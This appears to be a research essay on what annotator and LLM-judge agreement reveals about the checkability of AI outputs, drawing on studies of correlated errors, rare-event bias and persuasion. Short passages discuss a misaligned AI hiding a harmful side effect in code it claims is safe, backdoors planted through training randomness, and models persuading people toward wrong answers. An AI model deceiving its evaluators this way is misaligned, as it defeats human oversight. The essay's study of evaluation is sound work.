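Adding annotators makes the majority more accurate on ordinary items and less accurate on misleading ones. More votes cannot raise overall accuracy above the share of items that are ordinary.

In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026), students classified images of white blood cells as cancerous or not. When only 10% of the cells were cancerous, individual students missed 51.1% of them, and the majority vote of seven students missed even more. When a larger share of the cells was cancerous, the majority vote missed fewer than individuals did. The students knew how common cancerous cells were, and rarity seems to have biased them all towards answering "not cancerous".

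Harm labels often have a similar imbalance, so a larger panel might miss more of the harmful responses, although the study didn't test this. Raw agreement could still be high, as it often is when one label is rare. This kind of bias can be reduced. In a later field experiment, annotators missed fewer cancerous cells when half of the examples used for feedback were cancerous, or when they gave probabilities instead of yes-or-no answers.

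#### How many independent votes does a panel have?

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured shared error among nine language models that judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. If *k* judges' errors have an average correlation of φ, the panel provides about as much information as

*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)φ)

independent judges. With nine models and an average correlation of 0.39, this is about 2.2. The majority was right on 72% of items, compared with roughly 94% if the errors had been independent. Even when all nine models gave the same answer, they were wrong 9% of the time.

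Kohli's figures for human annotators are higher, at 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes depending on the dataset. But Kohli defined the right answer as the majority choice of 100 human annotators, so a mistake that most people make would count as correct. These figures therefore can't show how often people make the same mistake.

In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), which has an answer key, models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. On 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, but voting couldn't identify which one.

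A majority vote can be at least as accurate as its average member even when the members' errors are correlated. *Unanimously Bullish* (2026) proves, for one standard model of correlated voters, that a majority of three becomes steadily less accurate as the correlation rises. Its accuracy falls from 3*p*² − 2*p*³ when the voters are independent to *p*, the accuracy of a single voter, when they always vote alike.

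#### A test with low agreement

*Inter-Agent Influence* (2026) had people check a language model's labels for persuasion, deception and coercion in conversations between AI agents. On one set of yes-or-no questions, two annotators agreed with each other 68% of the time, with a kappa of 0.27. When they agreed, their answer matched the model's label 84% of the time. These figures imply that a single annotator matched the model's label about 73% of the time on average. Keeping only the questions on which both annotators agreed therefore made the human labels more consistent with the model's, but it excluded about a third of the questions.

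If the annotators had departed from the model's labels independently, the rate would have been about 88%, so they seem to have shared some of those departures. The shared departures need not have been mistakes, because the annotators and the model were partly applying different standards for persuasion techniques. The annotators tended to follow the written definitions, while the model tended to follow its examples, which were somewhat broader.

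Another part of the study provides less evidence, although its results look more impressive. Annotators judged whether the model's findings were correct and agreed 76% of the time, with a kappa of 0.14. When they agreed, they judged the finding correct 94% of the time. But they approved most findings, and if they had approved the same share at random, that figure would have been about 96%.

#### When the disagreement is about values

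A split in values can produce the same numbers as independent mistakes. Suppose that in every comparison 75.5% of people firmly prefer one response and the rest firmly prefer the other. Two people will again agree 63% of the time, and a majority of five will choose the more popular response 90% of the time. But the 90% is the chance of identifying the majority's preference, not a right answer. However many people vote, about a quarter of them will get a response they like less.

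### Agreeing on values but not on consequences

In the same LessWrong exchange, eggsyntax argued that shared values would not make an AI's actions easy to check. Even if everyone accepted one exact formula for how good an outcome is, someone would still have to work out what outcome a proposed action would lead to. A misaligned AI might know of a terrible side effect that the evaluator had not noticed. It could supply a million lines of code and claim that running them would produce a cure for cancer and do no harm. Nearly everyone wants the cure, but confirming the claim in advance might be impossible.

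Millidge's defender replied that people are much better at judging and criticising outcomes than at achieving them. But eggsyntax thought this missed the point, because recognising a good outcome is different from verifying beforehand that an action will produce one. That seems right, since knowing what we want from a cancer treatment doesn't tell us what a program will do. As a possible remedy, eggsyntax mentioned demanding a machine-checkable proof of safety before running the code, but this would work only if every developer insisted on one.

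Disagreement about consequences can be evidence that checking is hard, as when researchers in the TASTE study made conflicting predictions that nobody could test without doing the research. But people can also agree because they lack the same information. *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* gives the example of a backdoor, a hidden flaw that can be exploited later. An attacker can plant one in an AI model by controlling only the randomness used during training. Reviewers who didn't know this could all agree to approve the training code.

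Learning the outcome can correct such mistakes. In Jones and colleagues' experiments, participants discussed questions with a language model that argued for an assigned answer. When they learned the right answer after each conversation, they followed a consistently accurate model 67% of the time and a consistently wrong one 21% of the time. Without this feedback, they followed the accurate model 38% of the time and the wrong one 48% of the time.

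Participants also became more confident without becoming more accurate. In the first experiment, the final conversation raised their average confidence from 21% to 76%, while their accuracy went from 51% to 47%. The researchers had chosen questions that participants were unusually unsure about, which probably made people easier to persuade.

Jones and colleagues point out that feedback outside a laboratory is often late, as with financial or dietary advice, or hard to interpret, as with a job application that could have failed for many reasons. For some historical and political questions, feedback never comes. An annotator who prefers one piece of career advice to another will rarely find out whether it worked. If two annotators agree on which advice sounds better, that is weak evidence that either can tell which would work better.

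### What agreement can establish

If each question has one right answer and everyone is trying to give it, low agreement is enough to show that individual annotators make mistakes. At 63% agreement on yes-or-no questions, at least 18.5% of the labels must be wrong. That is a good reason not to trust one annotator's label, but it doesn't show that the judgment would still be unreliable with more time, better tools or several independent annotators. Where there may be no single right answer, low agreement shows only that the labels depend on who gives them.

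To learn whether a judgment is checkable, researchers also need to know what standard each annotator used and how often they applied it correctly. Giving annotators the same item twice shows only how stable their answers are. Accuracy on items with known answers is more informative, especially if researchers report it separately for good and bad outputs, because an annotator who approves everything will look accurate if most outputs are good.

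Known answers also let researchers measure whether annotators make the same mistakes, as the correlations in Wen and colleagues' programming task do. *JABER* (2026) applies a related idea to quality control for labels from people and AI models. When judges agree, the method assigns probabilities to two explanations, that the label is correct or that the judges share a bias, and updates them as new judgments arrive.

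Checkability includes effort, so we also need to measure how much effort a judgment takes. Yang and colleagues' lawyers took a median of 1.9 minutes per comparison, compared with 4.7 minutes to score a document against a detailed list of criteria, and their comparisons matched the intended order more often than their scores did. But the researchers suggest that the lawyers may have been faster partly because they relied on shortcuts such as length. A quick judgment counts as easy checking only if it tests the quality that people care about.

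Agreement measured on one model's responses may not carry over to another's. In *FFE-Hallu* (2026), two native speakers of Persian labelled models' responses about idioms and proverbs as correct, incorrect or invented. On one task, their raw agreement was 94.0% for Alibaba's Qwen3-235B and 91.5% for OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The paper attributes higher agreement on weaker models to their more obvious inventions. But kappa was 0.58 for Qwen3-235B, the lowest of the six models, and 0.84 for GPT-4.1, the highest. The high raw rate for Qwen3-235B may mostly reflect both annotators giving the same label to most of its responses. The annotators and the task were the same for every model, so a single agreement rate could not describe how checkable the task was.
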